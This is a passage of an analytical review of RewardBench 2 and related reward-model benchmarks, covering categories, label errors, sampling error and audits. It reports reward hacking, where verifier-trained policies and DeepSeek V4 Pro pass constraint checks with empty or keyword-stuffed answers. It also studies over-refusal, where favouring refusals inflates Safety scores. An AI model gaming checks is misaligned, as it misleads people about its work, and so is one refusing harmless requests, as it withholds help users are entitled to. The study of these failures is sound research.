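Precise instruction following is the weakest category for all 21 models in the RewardBench 2 results. The median score is 45.0%, and 19 of the models score between 35% and 60%. The two exceptions are Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 61.9%, and Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, with 66.3%.

A larger starting model did not help. The table compares the best reward models that Malik and colleagues trained on the same data from small and large versions of the same language model.

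| Starting model and training data | Factuality, 8B | Factuality, 70B | Precise IF, 8B | Precise IF, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 SFT, Tulu's data | 74.3 | 79.6 | 35.6 | 32.5 |
| Tulu 3 SFT, Tulu's and Skywork's data | 73.3 | 80.8 | 38.8 | 36.9 |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct, Tulu's and Skywork's data | 74.3 | 81.3 | 44.4 | 41.9 |

The larger models know more facts, which probably explains their higher Factuality scores, but checking where the emojis are doesn't require knowledge. The drops in Precise IF are only three to five items out of 160, so they may be due to chance.

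Reward models also did poorly on the IFEval part of PPE, where Frick and colleagues paired a response that followed the instructions with one from the same model that didn't. Nine trained reward models chose the correct response in 54% to 64% of pairs, LLM judges in 56% to 58%, and the verbosity baseline in 52%. Claude 3.5, prompted as a judge, was right on 86% of the mathematics pairs but only 58% of the IFEval pairs.

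These percentages look similar to those from RewardBench 2, but random guessing is right twice as often with pairs as with four responses. If a reward model's scores for obedient and disobedient responses follow bell curves of equal width, 54% accuracy on pairs corresponds to picking the right response out of four about 29% of the time, and 64% corresponds to about 40%. By this rough conversion, the PPE items were harder for the two reward models in both sets of results. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B scored 61% on the pairs, equivalent to about 36%, and 42.5% on RewardBench 2. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B scored 54%, equivalent to about 29%, and 40.3% on RewardBench 2. One possible reason is that PPE takes its labels directly from the verifier, so some of its obedient responses may be poor answers that a reward model reasonably scores low.

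### Is a reward model needed when a program can check?

A developer who has a verifier function can use its output directly as the training reward. Pyatkin and colleagues did this with an 8-billion-parameter Tulu model, which then followed constraints far more often but became a worse chatbot. One prompt asked how far a flower shop should cut its prices to maximise profit, and required certain keywords, highlighted sections and at least 972 words. The trained model repeated the keywords in bold and gave no solution. This is reward hacking, in which a policy earns a high reward without doing what the developer wanted.

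They then added an ordinary reward model to judge whether the response answered the prompt. A response that passed the verifier earned an extra 1 point if the reward model scored it above 7, roughly that model's average score, and lost 0.5 points otherwise. They made no adjustment for responses that failed the verifier. The table shows the results, using AlpacaEval 2 to measure general chat quality.

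| Policy | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| Trained with the verifier only | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| Trained with the verifier and the reward model | 86.1 | 30 | 31.6 |

The reward model prevented most of the damage to chat quality, but most of the gain on IFBench also disappeared. In this arrangement the program checks the constraints, so the reward model doesn't need to. A high Precise IF score would therefore be of little use, and the reward model's other skills would matter more.

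Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, found the same damage more widely. They trained five model configurations with verifier rewards, which raised the average share of IFBench constraints satisfied from 27.0% to 44.9%. An LLM judge's average quality rating, on a scale from 1 to 10, fell from 4.51 to 2.96. The decline was largest for word-level constraints, which supports the decision to remove the strictest of these from RewardBench 2. Models without this particular training showed the problem too. DeepSeek V4 Pro gave a good explanation when asked a question alone, but when the prompt also required exactly five numbers, it responded only "No. 0 1 2 3 4" and passed the check.

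They also tested a remedy that needs no reward model. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a response y, given a request x and a constraint c, satisfies

p(y | x, c) ∝ p(c | x, y) · p(y | x).

The verifier stands in for the first factor, whether the response satisfies the constraint. A reward based only on the verifier leaves out the second factor, how likely the response would be if the user had made the request without the constraint. That likelihood is very low for near-empty responses like DeepSeek's.

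The remedy, CALIF, estimates the second factor with a frozen copy of the original model. It computes the average log-probability per token for each of two reference responses, one written with the constraint and one without. A new response that satisfies at least one constraint earns a small bonus if its average falls between these two values. If its average is above the upper value, it earns nothing, even for obeying the constraint. The upper limit is necessary because rewarding likely text without one led one model to write long, repetitive responses.

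With CALIF, the share of constraints satisfied rose to 34.6%, a gain less than half as large as with the verifier alone, but quality stayed at 4.59. When Yoon and colleagues used a stronger LLM judge for the bonus instead, quality ratings were slightly higher, but that judge had an advantage on this measure because it had the same scoring instructions as the final evaluation. The experiments show that a developer can protect quality during such training without a separate reward model.

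Outside training, there is often no verifier. When a user writes a rule in their own words, a reward model used for best-of-N sampling has to choose among the responses without a program that checks the rule. A judge that can run code, as in the Skill-RM system described earlier, could write such a program on the spot, but an ordinary reward model can't.

### Constraints that need a reader

Many rules people care about, such as a request to sound sympathetic, can't be checked by a simple script. *IF-RewardBench* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) includes such rules in its 842 instructions, which average more than five constraints each and cover style and social situation as well as length and format. Some constraints came with scripts to check them, and for the rest two people independently judged whether each response complied.

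The benchmark counts a response as better only if it satisfies every constraint the other one satisfies and at least one more, which avoids weighing one constraint against another. As in RewardBench 2, all responses to an instruction come from one model. Two further annotators then reviewed each comparison, and the benchmark kept the 71.2% whose labels both judged correct.

The results use Kendall's correlation, which is 1 if a model orders every pair correctly and 0 if it orders half of them correctly. Gemini 3 Flash, an LLM judge, reached 0.513. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the best model on Precise IF, reached only 0.133, which means it ordered roughly 57% of pairs correctly. It did little better, at 0.153, on instructions without a system prompt or earlier turns, which are closest to the items in RewardBench 2. Two responses to these instructions may differ on just one constraint out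 of five, which makes them harder to tell apart. Still, despite leading on Precise IF, the model did not reliably judge a wider range of instructions.

Wen and colleagues also describe RewardBench 2's instruction-following items as approaching saturation. They had five judge models compare responses in pairs, which is easier than picking one of four, so their finding does not contradict the low scores of ordinary reward models.

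Judges did better when they received a checklist of constraints and assessed each one separately. The correlation for GLM-4.6, an open-weight language model, rose from 0.270 to 0.422, perhaps because it no longer had to find the constraints in a long instruction. Even with checklists, judges were generally better on numerical and format rules than on style and social situation. A test restricted to rules a program can check therefore leaves out the constraints that judges assess least accurately.

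The evidence conflicts on whether judges overlook violations. Wen and colleagues found that all the language models they tested were weak at detecting them, while *SEQUOR* (2026) found that four LLM judges detected violations more easily than they confirmed compliance. The difference may come from how the violations were produced. *SEQUOR* used models that were told to break the constraint, which probably made the violations obvious. In IF-RewardBench, Wen and colleagues used responses from models that were trying to comply, whose violations are probably harder to catch, as with natural factual errors. Violations were also the minority there, since the responses satisfied 74.6% of the constraints.

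## Testing mathematics, safety, relevance and questions with many right answers

A short program can check whether a response contains the letter u, but it can't reliably mark an open-ended physics answer or decide whether a request should be refused. Malik and colleagues therefore had to use other methods to determine the right response in the four remaining categories of RewardBench 2, and those methods affect what a high score means.

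### Mathematics

The 183 mathematics prompts range from school geometry to university-level calculus and chemistry. The reference answers come from a majority vote over 40 responses per question, five from each of eight language models. This usually works because correct calculations reach the same answer, while mistakes tend to lead to different ones.

The vote is wrong when many models make the same mistake. It is also hard to tell whether two answers match, because responses may round differently or use different units. The builders had Llama 3.1 8B Instruct compare each response with the reference, but it made mistakes too, so they read every item themselves.

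Each item needs three incorrect responses, so a question that nearly all 40 responses answered correctly can't be used. A question should also fail the manual check if most models agreed on a wrong answer. The category therefore consists mainly of problems that 2024 models solved some of the time, with few that none of them solved.

Formatting seems less likely to reveal the correct response here than in the first RewardBench, where the correct solution always had its answer in a `\boxed{}` command. In the triangle item described earlier, one of the wrong responses boxes its answer and the correct one does not.

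Malik and colleagues write that in mathematics "the base model overwhelmingly affects performance", while the preference data show no clear trend. The table gives the scores of their best reward model for each combination of base model and preference data.

| Starting model | Tulu's data | Skywork's data | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | 64.5 | 71.6 | 71.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 63.9 | 66.7 | 61.7 |
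| Tulu 3 8B SFT | 62.3 | 60.7 | 57.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | not trained | not trained | 69.9 |

When trained on both datasets, the reward model built on Qwen beats the one built on the similar-sized Llama by 10 points and the one built on the 70-billion-parameter Llama by only three items. Qwen's chat models are good at mathematics, and the skill appears to carry over to the reward model. But with Tulu's data alone, the three small models are within four items of one another, so "overwhelmingly" is too strong. The results better support the conclusion that a good starting model helps more than merging preference datasets, which lowered the scores of both the small Llama model and the Tulu model.

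LLM judges have a clear advantage here, probably because they can work through the problem before giving a verdict. Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 89.8%, while the best ordinary reward model in the published results scores 77.6%. Giving a judge general advice about good responses adds almost nothing to its score. In *Auto-Rubric* (2025), which gives judges written criteria learned from preference data, Qwen3-32B scored 85.8% without the criteria and 86.3% with them, a difference of one item.

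### Safety

A safety label depends on a policy about what a chatbot should refuse. RewardBench 2 adapts its policy from CoCoNot, a 2024 dataset by Brahman and colleagues about when a language model should not comply with a request. CoCoNot sorts such requests into types, which go well beyond dangerous requests, and has rubrics for judging the responses. Malik and colleagues left out four of the types because researchers still argue about how models should behave. These are questions on subjective matters, underspecified questions, requests that need a medium the model doesn't handle, and requests that treat the model as a person.

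GPT-4o then applied the adapted rubrics to decide whether each response complied, and people checked all 450 items. The builders took bad responses from old and permissive models, and also wrote system prompts that got other models to comply. When a prompt asked for private information, such as a famous person's home address, they told the model to make up the answer.

In the printed example, a user asks for a detailed guide to building a homemade tattoo gun. The chosen response declines and warns of infection and scarring, while the three rejected ones begin to explain how to build it. Plenty of adults would want the guide, and a reader could prefer one of the rejected responses without getting any fact wrong. So even with the four disputed types removed, some labels depend on a policy that reasonable people could reject.

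A more serious weakness is that, by the builders' account, every item combines one noncompliant response with three compliant ones. A reward model could therefore get 100% by always giving the least compliant response the highest score, without distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones. Such a model would also score a refusal highest when someone asked for a pancake recipe. The best of the 21 models in the published results gets 96.9%. A model that always scored compliant responses highest would get 0%, below the 25% expected from guessing.

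A cruder model that simply rewarded the words "I'm sorry" might score somewhat below 100%, because the rubrics sometimes allow a partial refusal. According to the paper's summary, the category covers correctly complying with requests as well as refusing them, but neither the paper's description of the items nor its example includes a case where compliance is the right response.

The Safety category of the first RewardBench had 740 prompts, including 250 from the XSTest dataset for which the chosen response was the helpful one. These 250 are harmless requests containing words that sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. A reward model that always favoured refusals would have got only the other 490 right, for a score of 66.2%. Three of the 20 best open models that Lambert and colleagues list scored between 65% and 70% on Safety, so readers need the separate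 score on the 250 harmless prompts to tell whether these models judged requests poorly or just favoured refusals.

RewardBench 2 has no such check, so its Safety scores are hard to interpret near the top, where 17 of the 21 listed models exceed 90%. Training on Skywork's data instead of Tulu's raised the score by about 5 points for reward models built on Llama and Qwen, and by 7 for the one built on Tulu 3 8B SFT. Those models may have become better at recognising harmful requests, or they may only have started to score refusals higher. The written criteria in *Auto-Rubric* raised Qwen3-32B's score from 77.1% to 87.5%, and this gain has the same two possible explanations.

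A reward model that scores 88% on Safety could raise its overall average by two points by favouring every refusal. It would probably lose little elsewhere, since the other categories are not designed to test unnecessary refusals. A policy trained with it could then learn to refuse harmless requests. To check for this, a developer needs a second test with prompts that a chatbot should answer.

### Relevance

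The 495 items in the Focus category test whether a reward model can detect when a good-looking response answers a different question. The method comes from LLMBar, a test for LLM judges that Zeng and colleagues presented in 2024. Many of its pairs contain one response that follows the instruction and one that looks good but doesn't. For one group of pairs, called GPTInst, GPT-4 wrote an instruction similar to the original, and the response to the new instruction was used as the rejected response.

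Focus works in much the same way. A language model slightly changes a user's prompt, and responses to the altered versions become rejected responses to the original. One user asked for the arguments for and against using the atomic bomb in 1945. The chosen response covers both sides, while the three rejected ones discuss the effects on international relations, the environmental damage, and how American public opinion changed. All four could be good essays, so a reward model has to check each one against the user's question.

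Malik and colleagues checked the method and not every item, because the labels follow directly from this procedure. A response to an altered prompt may sometimes answer the original well enough, but such cases are probably rare, because the best reward model agrees with 98.4% of the labels. That reasoning fails if the rewriting leaves some trace that identifies the rejected responses. A tester could check for this by scoring the responses without the prompt. Accuracy should then fall to about 25%, and a much higher figure would indicate such a trace.

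The choice of preference data affects scores far more here than in mathematics. The reward model built on Tulu 3 8B SFT scored 71.3% when trained on Tulu's data and 93.7% when trained on Skywork's. A larger starting model did not help. The 70-billion-parameter version trained on Tulu's data scored 63.2%.

The history of the benchmarks probably explains this. Malik and colleagues say Skywork's data were selected to produce reward models that score very highly on existing benchmarks. The leading benchmark was the first RewardBench, whose Chat Hard category took 419 of its 456 pairs from LLMBar. Reward models trained on data that raise scores on those pairs should also do well on Focus, which repeats LLMBar's method with new prompts. The new prompts stop a reward model from scoring well by memorising the items, but developers could still have selected data that suit this kind of test.

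Several LLM judges do surprisingly badly. Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 80.5%, while Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.2-3B, a much smaller ordinary reward model, scores 96.0%. Gemini can surely distinguish the reasons for a bombing from its effects on the environment, so its errors may come from giving more weight to how thorough or well written a response is, or from judging some of the rejected responses close enough to the question.

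The Focus category is close to saturation, and it covers only one kind of irrelevance. Its rejected responses don't answer the question at all, whereas the padded biographies in the FactGRPO experiments described earlier answered it and then added true but irrelevant claims. A reward model could reach 98% on Focus and still score a correct answer higher when it is padded.

### Questions with many right answers

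The prompt "Name a color of the rainbow" has seven right answers. Most benchmarks can't use it because they allow only one chosen response per item, so they would have to treat the other six as wrong. The Ties category has 102 prompts of this kind, which Malik and colleagues wrote with help from AI models. For each prompt, a reward model scores a list of right and wrong answers and has to satisfy two conditions.

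The first condition is that every right answer scores higher than every wrong one:

lowest right score > highest wrong score.

The second is that the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the right ones:

lowest right score − highest wrong score > highest right score − lowest right score.

The category score is a weighted combination of the two, but the paper does not give the weights. It describes the gap only as the margin between correct and incorrect answers, so the formula above uses the strictest reading, which compares the lowest-scoring right answer with the highest-scoring wrong one. On that reading, a model that satisfies the second condition always satisfies the first, because the spread can't be negative. Adding a constant to every score, or multiplying every score by the same positive number, changes neither result, so the test is fair to reward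 models with different scales.

The scores below are for three imaginary reward models. Red is the highest-scoring right answer, indigo is the lowest-scoring right answer, and brown is the highest-scoring wrong answer.

| | Model C | Model D | Model E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 3.2 | 5.0 | 3.2 |
| Indigo | 2.6 | 2.6 | 1.2 |
| Brown | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Gap (indigo minus brown) | 1.2 | 1.2 | −0.2 |
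| Spread (red minus indigo) | 0.6 | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| Right answers all beat wrong ones | Yes | Yes | No |
| Gap exceeds spread | Yes | No | No |

Model E fails both conditions because it scores brown above indigo. Model D scores the rainbow colours above other colours, but it arbitrarily scores red much higher than indigo. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the difference of 2.4 between its scores for red and indigo gives a 92% probability that red is better, while the difference of 1.2 between indigo and brown gives only a 77% probability that indigo is better.

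### What a spread does to a policy

In best-of-N sampling, Models C and D would both return "red" whenever it appeared among the N responses. The size of the spread matters in training.

If RLHF reached the best possible balance between high scores and the penalty for drifting from the starting model, the policy would give each response the probability

π(response) ∝ π_ref(response) · exp(score / β),

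where π_ref is the starting model and β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the starting model says "red", "indigo" and "brown" equally often, and β is 1. With Model C's scores, the trained policy would say "red" 1.8 times as often as "indigo", and "indigo" 3.3 times as often as "brown". With Model D's scores, it would say "red" 11 times as often as "indigo". Training would then do more to make the policy repeat one right answer than to steer it away from the wrong one. This is why Malik and colleagues compare the spread with the gap.

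Passing the test does not guarantee variety, though. In their PPO experiments, Malik and colleagues used a β of 0.05, which multiplies every difference by 20. At that setting, even Model C's spread of 0.6 would make "red" more than 160,000 times as likely as "indigo" at the optimum. Real training stops long before that point but moves in the same direction. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) argues mathematically for a related point: when several responses are equally good under the main reward, a small bonus for one of them breaks the tie and makes it the only optimal choice. Developers can use this deliberately, for example to get shorter responses, but an accidental preference for red works in the same way.

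The training process itself can also reduce a policy's variety. *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (2025) traces the loss to biases in how reinforcement learning selects and reinforces correct solutions. The usual remedy, a bonus for spreading probability over more responses, makes the policy less accurate, probably because some of the probability goes to wrong responses. The paper instead adjusts the reward to encourage variety only among correct solutions, and argues mathematically that this improves both accuracy and variety. Training might need such an adjustment even when the reward model has a perfect Ties score.

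### Where the spread comes from

Ordinary preference training can create a spread in scores between equally correct answers because each pair needs a chosen and a rejected response. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) gives an example with two correct answers that mean the same thing, "Color cinematography" and "Color motion-picture photography". A reward model scored one 7.719 and the other 7.469. A method that pairs the highest- and lowest-scoring responses from a group then treated the higher-scoring answer as chosen and the other as rejected.

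When the two scores differ by 0.25, the Bradley-Terry loss is 0.58, and it keeps falling as the difference grows. Training on this pair therefore pushes the scores further apart even though the responses are equally good, and the reward model can separate them only by learning to reward something superficial, such as certain words. If the data contained the same pair labelled both ways equally often, training would bring the scores closer together, but a single automatic label does not correct the gap.

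*The Flip Side of RLHF* proposes a remedy that compares each response with a threshold for the prompt, here 5.375. Both answers are above it, so both count as good and training does not contrast them. This should help with items like those in Ties, provided the threshold separates right answers from wrong ones.

### Scores on Ties

Larger starting models do better on Ties, but not on precise instruction following. When trained on both datasets together, the large Tulu model scored 83.1 on Ties and the small one 60.6, while the large Llama model scored 88.3 and the small one 76.4. But the small Qwen model also scored high, reaching 87.6 with both datasets, compared with 62.4 with Tulu's data alone and 56.0 with Skywork's alone. There is no obvious explanation for this jump.

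According to the Allen Institute for AI's code documentation, LLM judges must rate each response separately in this category instead of picking the best, because a prompt can have more than 20 responses. Judges often give equal marks, which can help here because a judge that gives all seven colours a 10 has a spread of zero. Even so, Claude 3.7 Sonnet has the lowest Ties score of the 21 listed models, at 67.2.

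Researchers who test only judges often leave out the Ties category. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) omits it because Ties uses a different procedure. In the other five categories, the paper counts an item as wrong whenever the chosen response shares the top score with another response. The official rule gives partial credit in that case, so the same judge can score lower in the paper than on the leaderboard.

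*Auto-Rubric* includes Ties and reports its largest improvement there, from 56.9% to 82.4%. It attributes the gain to written criteria helping the judge decide ambiguous cases. That explanation fits the category poorly, since a good judge should not favour one of two equally correct answers, such as red and green. The criteria may instead have helped it separate right answers from wrong ones. The two percentages match 58 and 84 items out of 102, which suggests that the researchers counted items instead of using the official weighted score. If so, their figures are not comparable with the published ones.

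Ties is also limited to questions whose right answers someone can list. People may still disagree about whether those answers are equally good, as some would leave indigo out of the rainbow. Variety often matters more in longer writing, where two very different wedding speeches can be equally good. Nobody can list all the good speeches in advance, so people would have to judge two speeches equally good to test whether a reward model treats them equally.

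## How sampling error, wrong labels and difficulty affect a ranking

A ranking of reward models is reliable if new items of the same kind would produce the same order. It is useful if the higher-ranked models also give better results in best-of-N sampling or training, which later sections examine. A ranking can be reliable without being useful. For example, a test of whether reward models prefer longer responses could give the same order with every new batch of items but be of little help in choosing a model.

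### Sampling error

On each item, a reward model gets either 1 point or 0. If it would get a share p of all such items right, its points have a mean of p and a variance of p(1 − p). Averaging over n independent items divides the variance by n. The standard error, which is the typical distance between the measured accuracy and the true one, is therefore

SE = √( p(1 − p) / n ).

Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which leads the RewardBench 2 results, scored 66.3% on the 160 items in Precise IF, with a standard error of 3.7 points. The true value is usually within two standard errors of the measured one, so the model's accuracy on an unlimited number of such items could be anywhere from 59% to 74%.

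The overall score is the average of six category scores, so its standard error is one sixth of the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. For the Skywork model this is 1.1 points, if Ties is treated as an ordinary accuracy. Precise IF, Mathematics and Ties contribute 91% of the variance, although they contain only 445 of the 1,865 items. Adding items to these three categories would make the average more reliable, but doubling the number of Focus items would hardly change its standard error.

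The runner-up, LMUnit-qwen2.5-72b, also has a standard error of about 1.1 points. If the two models' errors were independent, their variances would add, and the difference between their scores would have a standard error of 1.5 points. The Skywork model's 2-point lead (84.1 to 82.1) is within the margin of error of about 3 points. Two equally good models would differ by at least 2 points about one time in six. The models in eighth to fifteenth place are all within 1.4 points of one another, so their order means very little.

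The formula assumes the items are independent, so it understates the error for RewardBench's coding items, which include six versions of each problem. The standard error also applies to a single finished reward model, so it leaves out the variation between models trained by the same method. Malik and colleagues list two reward models with the same starting model, data, learning rate and number of training passes, which scored 60.0 and 59.1. A developer comparing training methods has to allow for this variation too.

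Small test sets can also make a published comparison seem more certain than it is. In *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, Gehrmann (2025) argues that reward model researchers should learn from the older field of evaluation metrics, and gives as one example CometKiwi, a small 2022 model that rates translations. On difficult English-to-Chinese pairs from a multilingual version of RewardBench, CometKiwi agreed with human raters 86% of the time, compared with 80% for GPT-4o. Gehrmann reports only whole percentages for this test, which suggests about 100 pairs per language direction. If so, the difference has a standard error of about 5 points, and a 6-point lead is weak evidence that CometKiwi is better.

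### Comparing two models item by item

Treating two models' errors as independent wastes information, because both models judged the same items. If a test happens to contain unusually hard questions, both scores fall and the difference between them may barely change. A paired comparison uses this by looking only at the items on which the models differ. If only the first model is right on b items and only the second is right on c items, the difference in accuracy is (b − c)/n, with a standard error of

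√( b + c − (b − c)²/n ) / n.

On Precise IF, the Skywork model got 106 items right and LMUnit got 87, a difference of 19 items or 11.9 points. If their errors were independent, the Skywork model alone would be right on about 48 items and LMUnit alone on about 29, and the standard error of the difference would be 5.4 points. If the models mostly failed the same items, those counts might be 29 and 10, and the standard error would fall to 3.8 points even though the difference would still be 19 items.

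The same applies to the overall lead. If the correlation between the two models' item results were 0.5 in every category, the margin would shrink from 3 points to 2.1, almost exactly the size of the lead. A higher correlation would make the margin smaller than the lead. Correlations above 0.5 do occur. When Land and Bikel chose 114 models for their audit of benchmark labels, they excluded models whose results correlated at 0.8 or more with another's, and the highest correlation that remained was 0.78. The published averages aren't enough to tell which model is ahead, but item-by-item records could be.

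### What wrong labels do to the scores

Suppose that a share e of the labels in a test with pairs is wrong, and that the wrong labels are spread at random. A reward model that picks the better response with probability a then has a measured accuracy of

a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e = e + a(1 − 2e).

With two responses per item, mislabeling a fraction e of the items multiplies the accuracy gap between any two models by 1 − 2e. If 10% of the labels are wrong, models with true accuracies of 90% and 80% score 82% and 74%. The better model still scores higher on average, but a tester would need about twice as many items to detect the gap with the same confidence. With four responses per item, the gap shrinks slightly less. The factor becomes 1 − 4e/3, because a model that errs has only a one in three chance of picking the response wrongly labeled as best.

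More items can make up for random label errors, but not for errors that favour particular models. If many labels reward length, for example, adding items labelled the same way only makes the wrong ranking look more certain. Gehrmann notes that such biases become more noticeable as the systems being tested become harder to tell apart.

Making a benchmark harder by keeping only the items that a good model fails can raise the share of wrong labels. For example, a set of 1,000 pairs might have 40 wrong labels. A model that picks the better response 90% of the time makes 96 mistakes on the 960 correctly labelled pairs. It is also marked wrong on 36 of the other 40 pairs for choosing the better response. The new test has 132 items, and 27% of its labels are wrong, compared with 4% in the original set.

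### The audit by item response theory

Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, estimates each test-taker's ability and each question's characteristics from a table of right and wrong answers. Land and Bikel applied it to 114 models from 2023 to 2026, including six reward models, and to 20,986 items from seven benchmarks. Land had also worked on RewardBench 2, one of the seven.

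For each item, they model the probability that a model agrees with the label as

P(agrees) = c + (d − c) · σ( a(θ − b) ).

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the item's difficulty, and a sets how sharply the probability changes with ability. The floor c is the probability for a very weak model, and the ceiling d is the probability for a very strong one. If the label is correct, d should be close to 1, but if it is wrong, d should be close to 0 because stronger models choose the other response more often.

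For a pair with a = 2, b = 0 and c = 0.5, if d is 1, a model with an ability of −1 agrees with the label 56% of the time, and a model with an ability of 1 agrees 94% of the time. If d is 0, the figures are 44% and 6%, so agreement falls as ability rises. Difficulty alone can't cause this fall, so the method uses it to try to distinguish a wrong label from a hard question.

Land and Bikel first dropped 1,822 items on which the leading answer was tied or invalid, or on which all the language models gave the same answer. They estimated each model's ability from 16,300 items where generally better models also did better. With those abilities fixed, they fitted every remaining item twice, with d = 1 and with d = 0. They flagged the 874 of 19,164 items (5%) with results that d = 0 explained better.

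To check the flags, they had GPT-5.4 read strong models' arguments for and against each label. It classified 81% of the flagged items and 3% of the unflagged ones as mislabelled or subjective. Because far more items were unflagged, those percentages correspond to roughly 710 flagged items and about 550 unflagged ones. By GPT-5.4's judgement, the method therefore missed around four in ten of the mislabelled or subjective items.

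Land and Bikel read the flagged items by hand and found several causes. Some labels follow a construction rule even when the result is poor. Others carry over mistakes from an older dataset. One pair, originally from MT-Bench, is about business etiquette in Japan, and its chosen response claims that women are expected to take the lead in meetings. Other items have no single best answer. One RM-Bench prompt is "How do I beat my wife in checkers?", and both responses refuse to help because they take it as a request about violence. The models were split on this item, so the filter for ties had already removed it.

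The method works only if stronger models are more likely to be right. On GPQA, whose labels come from experts, it flagged 6 of 165 items. Land and Bikel treat these as false alarms, in which weak models guessed and strong ones chose the same plausible wrong answer. GPT-5.4 may share such errors with the other strong models, so its verdicts are not an independent check. Item response theory also improves only a little on a much simpler method, which ranks items by how often the ten strongest models disagree with the label. When Land and Bikel ranked items this way, 79% of the top 874 were mislabelled or subjective.

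### The reward model that agrees with flagged labels

Most of the reward models agreed with the flagged labels about as often as other models did. The exception was Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the leader on RewardBench 2, which agreed with 78% of the flagged labels on preference benchmarks, compared with 38% for its peers. A model that judged responses only by their quality should tend to disagree with wrong labels, so the Skywork model's high agreement suggests that it learned something specific to these benchmarks.

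Land and Bikel suggest two explanations. The model's 40 million training pairs come from public preference datasets and may overlap with the benchmarks (contamination). Alternatively, its developers may have chosen data and settings that suited these tests. Skywork has not released the data for this generation of models, so outsiders can't check. Land and Bikel treat the high agreement as a reason to investigate, not as proof of either explanation.

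The effect could be larger than the Skywork model's lead over LMUnit. Land and Bikel flagged between 7% and 21% of items in the five RewardBench 2 categories they audited. If the Skywork model gained 40 points on those items relative to its peers, its overall average would rise by almost 4 points, twice that lead. This estimate is probably too high, because the 78% and 38% cover several benchmarks and may apply only to the most strongly flagged items. In addition, some of the flagged labels are correct.

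The Focus category gives a reason to doubt some of the flags. Land and Bikel flagged 42 of its items, but the Skywork model made only 8 mistakes in the whole category, so its choices must have matched at least 34 of the flagged labels. URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B, which ranks seventeenth overall, made 12 mistakes and must have matched at least 30. Language models made up most of the audit's panel, and as judges they tend to do worse on Focus than specialised reward models. Some flagged items may therefore have correct labels that strong language models mark as wrong.

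### How much difficulty comes from the format

Scores on RewardBench 2 are about 20 points lower than on RewardBench. Part of the drop comes from having four responses to choose from instead of two. If a reward model scores the correct response above any given wrong one 90% of the time, and the three comparisons are independent, it ranks the correct response first 0.9³, or 73%, of the time, so the format alone would lower its score by 17 points.

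The three comparisons share the chosen response, so accuracy probably falls less than it would if they were independent. The table shows how accuracy on pairs would translate to accuracy on four equally difficult responses under three assumptions. The second column uses the RewardBench score of Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B.

| Assumption | 90% on pairs becomes | 93.8% on pairs becomes |
|---|---|---|
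| The three comparisons are independent | 73% | 83% |
| Scores follow bell curves of equal width | 78% | 86% |
| The model knows some answers and guesses the rest | 85% | 91% |

Skywork's model scored 75.8% on RewardBench 2, a drop of 18 points. The format accounts for only about 3 to 11 of those points, and the rest comes from items that are harder for this model.

One reward model that Malik and colleagues trained scored 83.7% on RewardBench and 68.5% on RewardBench 2. The bell-curve assumption predicts 67% on RewardBench 2, so the change in format may explain the whole drop. Leading models may drop further because their developers had often tuned them to RewardBench. These estimates are rough because the two benchmarks cover different skills and the Ties section of RewardBench 2 does not use four responses.

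A harder format can still improve a ranking. Under the bell-curve assumption, two models that score 90% and 85% on pairs would score about 78% and 69% when choosing the best of four responses. The gap grows from 5 points to 9, while the standard error grows by only a third. The four-response test therefore separates the two models about as well as a test with 1.8 times as many pairs would, without requiring more prompts.

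### Where leading models still differ

The table covers the ten models with the highest averages in the published results. It compares the range of their scores with the standard error of a typical score, and gives the share of items that Land and Bikel flagged.

| Category | Lowest and highest score | Standard error | Flagged items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 67.4 to 87.2 | 1.9 | 10% |
| Precise IF | 37.2 to 66.3 | 4.0 | 21% |
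| Mathematics | 69.9 to 89.8 | 3.1 | 9% |
| Safety | 88.1 to 96.7 | 1.2 | 7% |
| Focus | 80.5 to 98.4 | 1.2 | 10% |
| Ties | 72.9 to 90.6 | 3.6 | Not audited |

Factuality separates these models best, with a range of about ten standard errors and plenty of room above the top score. Mathematics also separates them, but largely because the two Gemini judges are far ahead. Most of the others are too close together to rank with confidence. Focus has a wide range because Gemini and Claude score poorly on it. Six of the other seven models score between 94% and 98%.

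Precise IF has the widest range, but its results are the least certain because it has a large standard error and the highest share of flagged items. Most of the Skywork model's lead over the runner-up comes from this category.

### Correlations between benchmarks

Malik and colleagues tested 17 of their own reward models on RewardBench 2 and older benchmarks. The scores on RewardBench and RewardBench 2 have a Pearson correlation of 0.97, which suggests that the two rank models similarly.

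As a control, the researchers deliberately made three of the 17 models bad by training them on data with the chosen and rejected responses swapped. The worst of them scores 6.1% on RewardBench 2 and 21.9% on RewardBench, both far below chance. Any sensible test would rank such a model last, so its position doesn't help show whether two tests agree on the models a developer might use.

These three models affect the correlation so much because it depends on squared distances from the mean, and they account for about three quarters of the total squared variation in the RewardBench 2 scores. The table shows the published correlations with RewardBench 2 and the values for the other 14 models.

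| Benchmark | All 17 models | Without the three bad ones |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| PPE, correctness half | 0.95 | 0.81 |
| RM-Bench | 0.96 | 0.78 |
| PPE, human half | 0.89 | 0.46 |

The correlation with human votes falls by almost half. With only 14 models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.1 to 0.8, and it is even less certain because the models are closely related. Still, the published 0.89 is poor evidence that a test with correctness labels ranks competent reward models as human votes would. One of the deliberately bad models agreed with 62.2% of the votes, about as often as the good ones, but scored only 41.4% on RewardBench 2.

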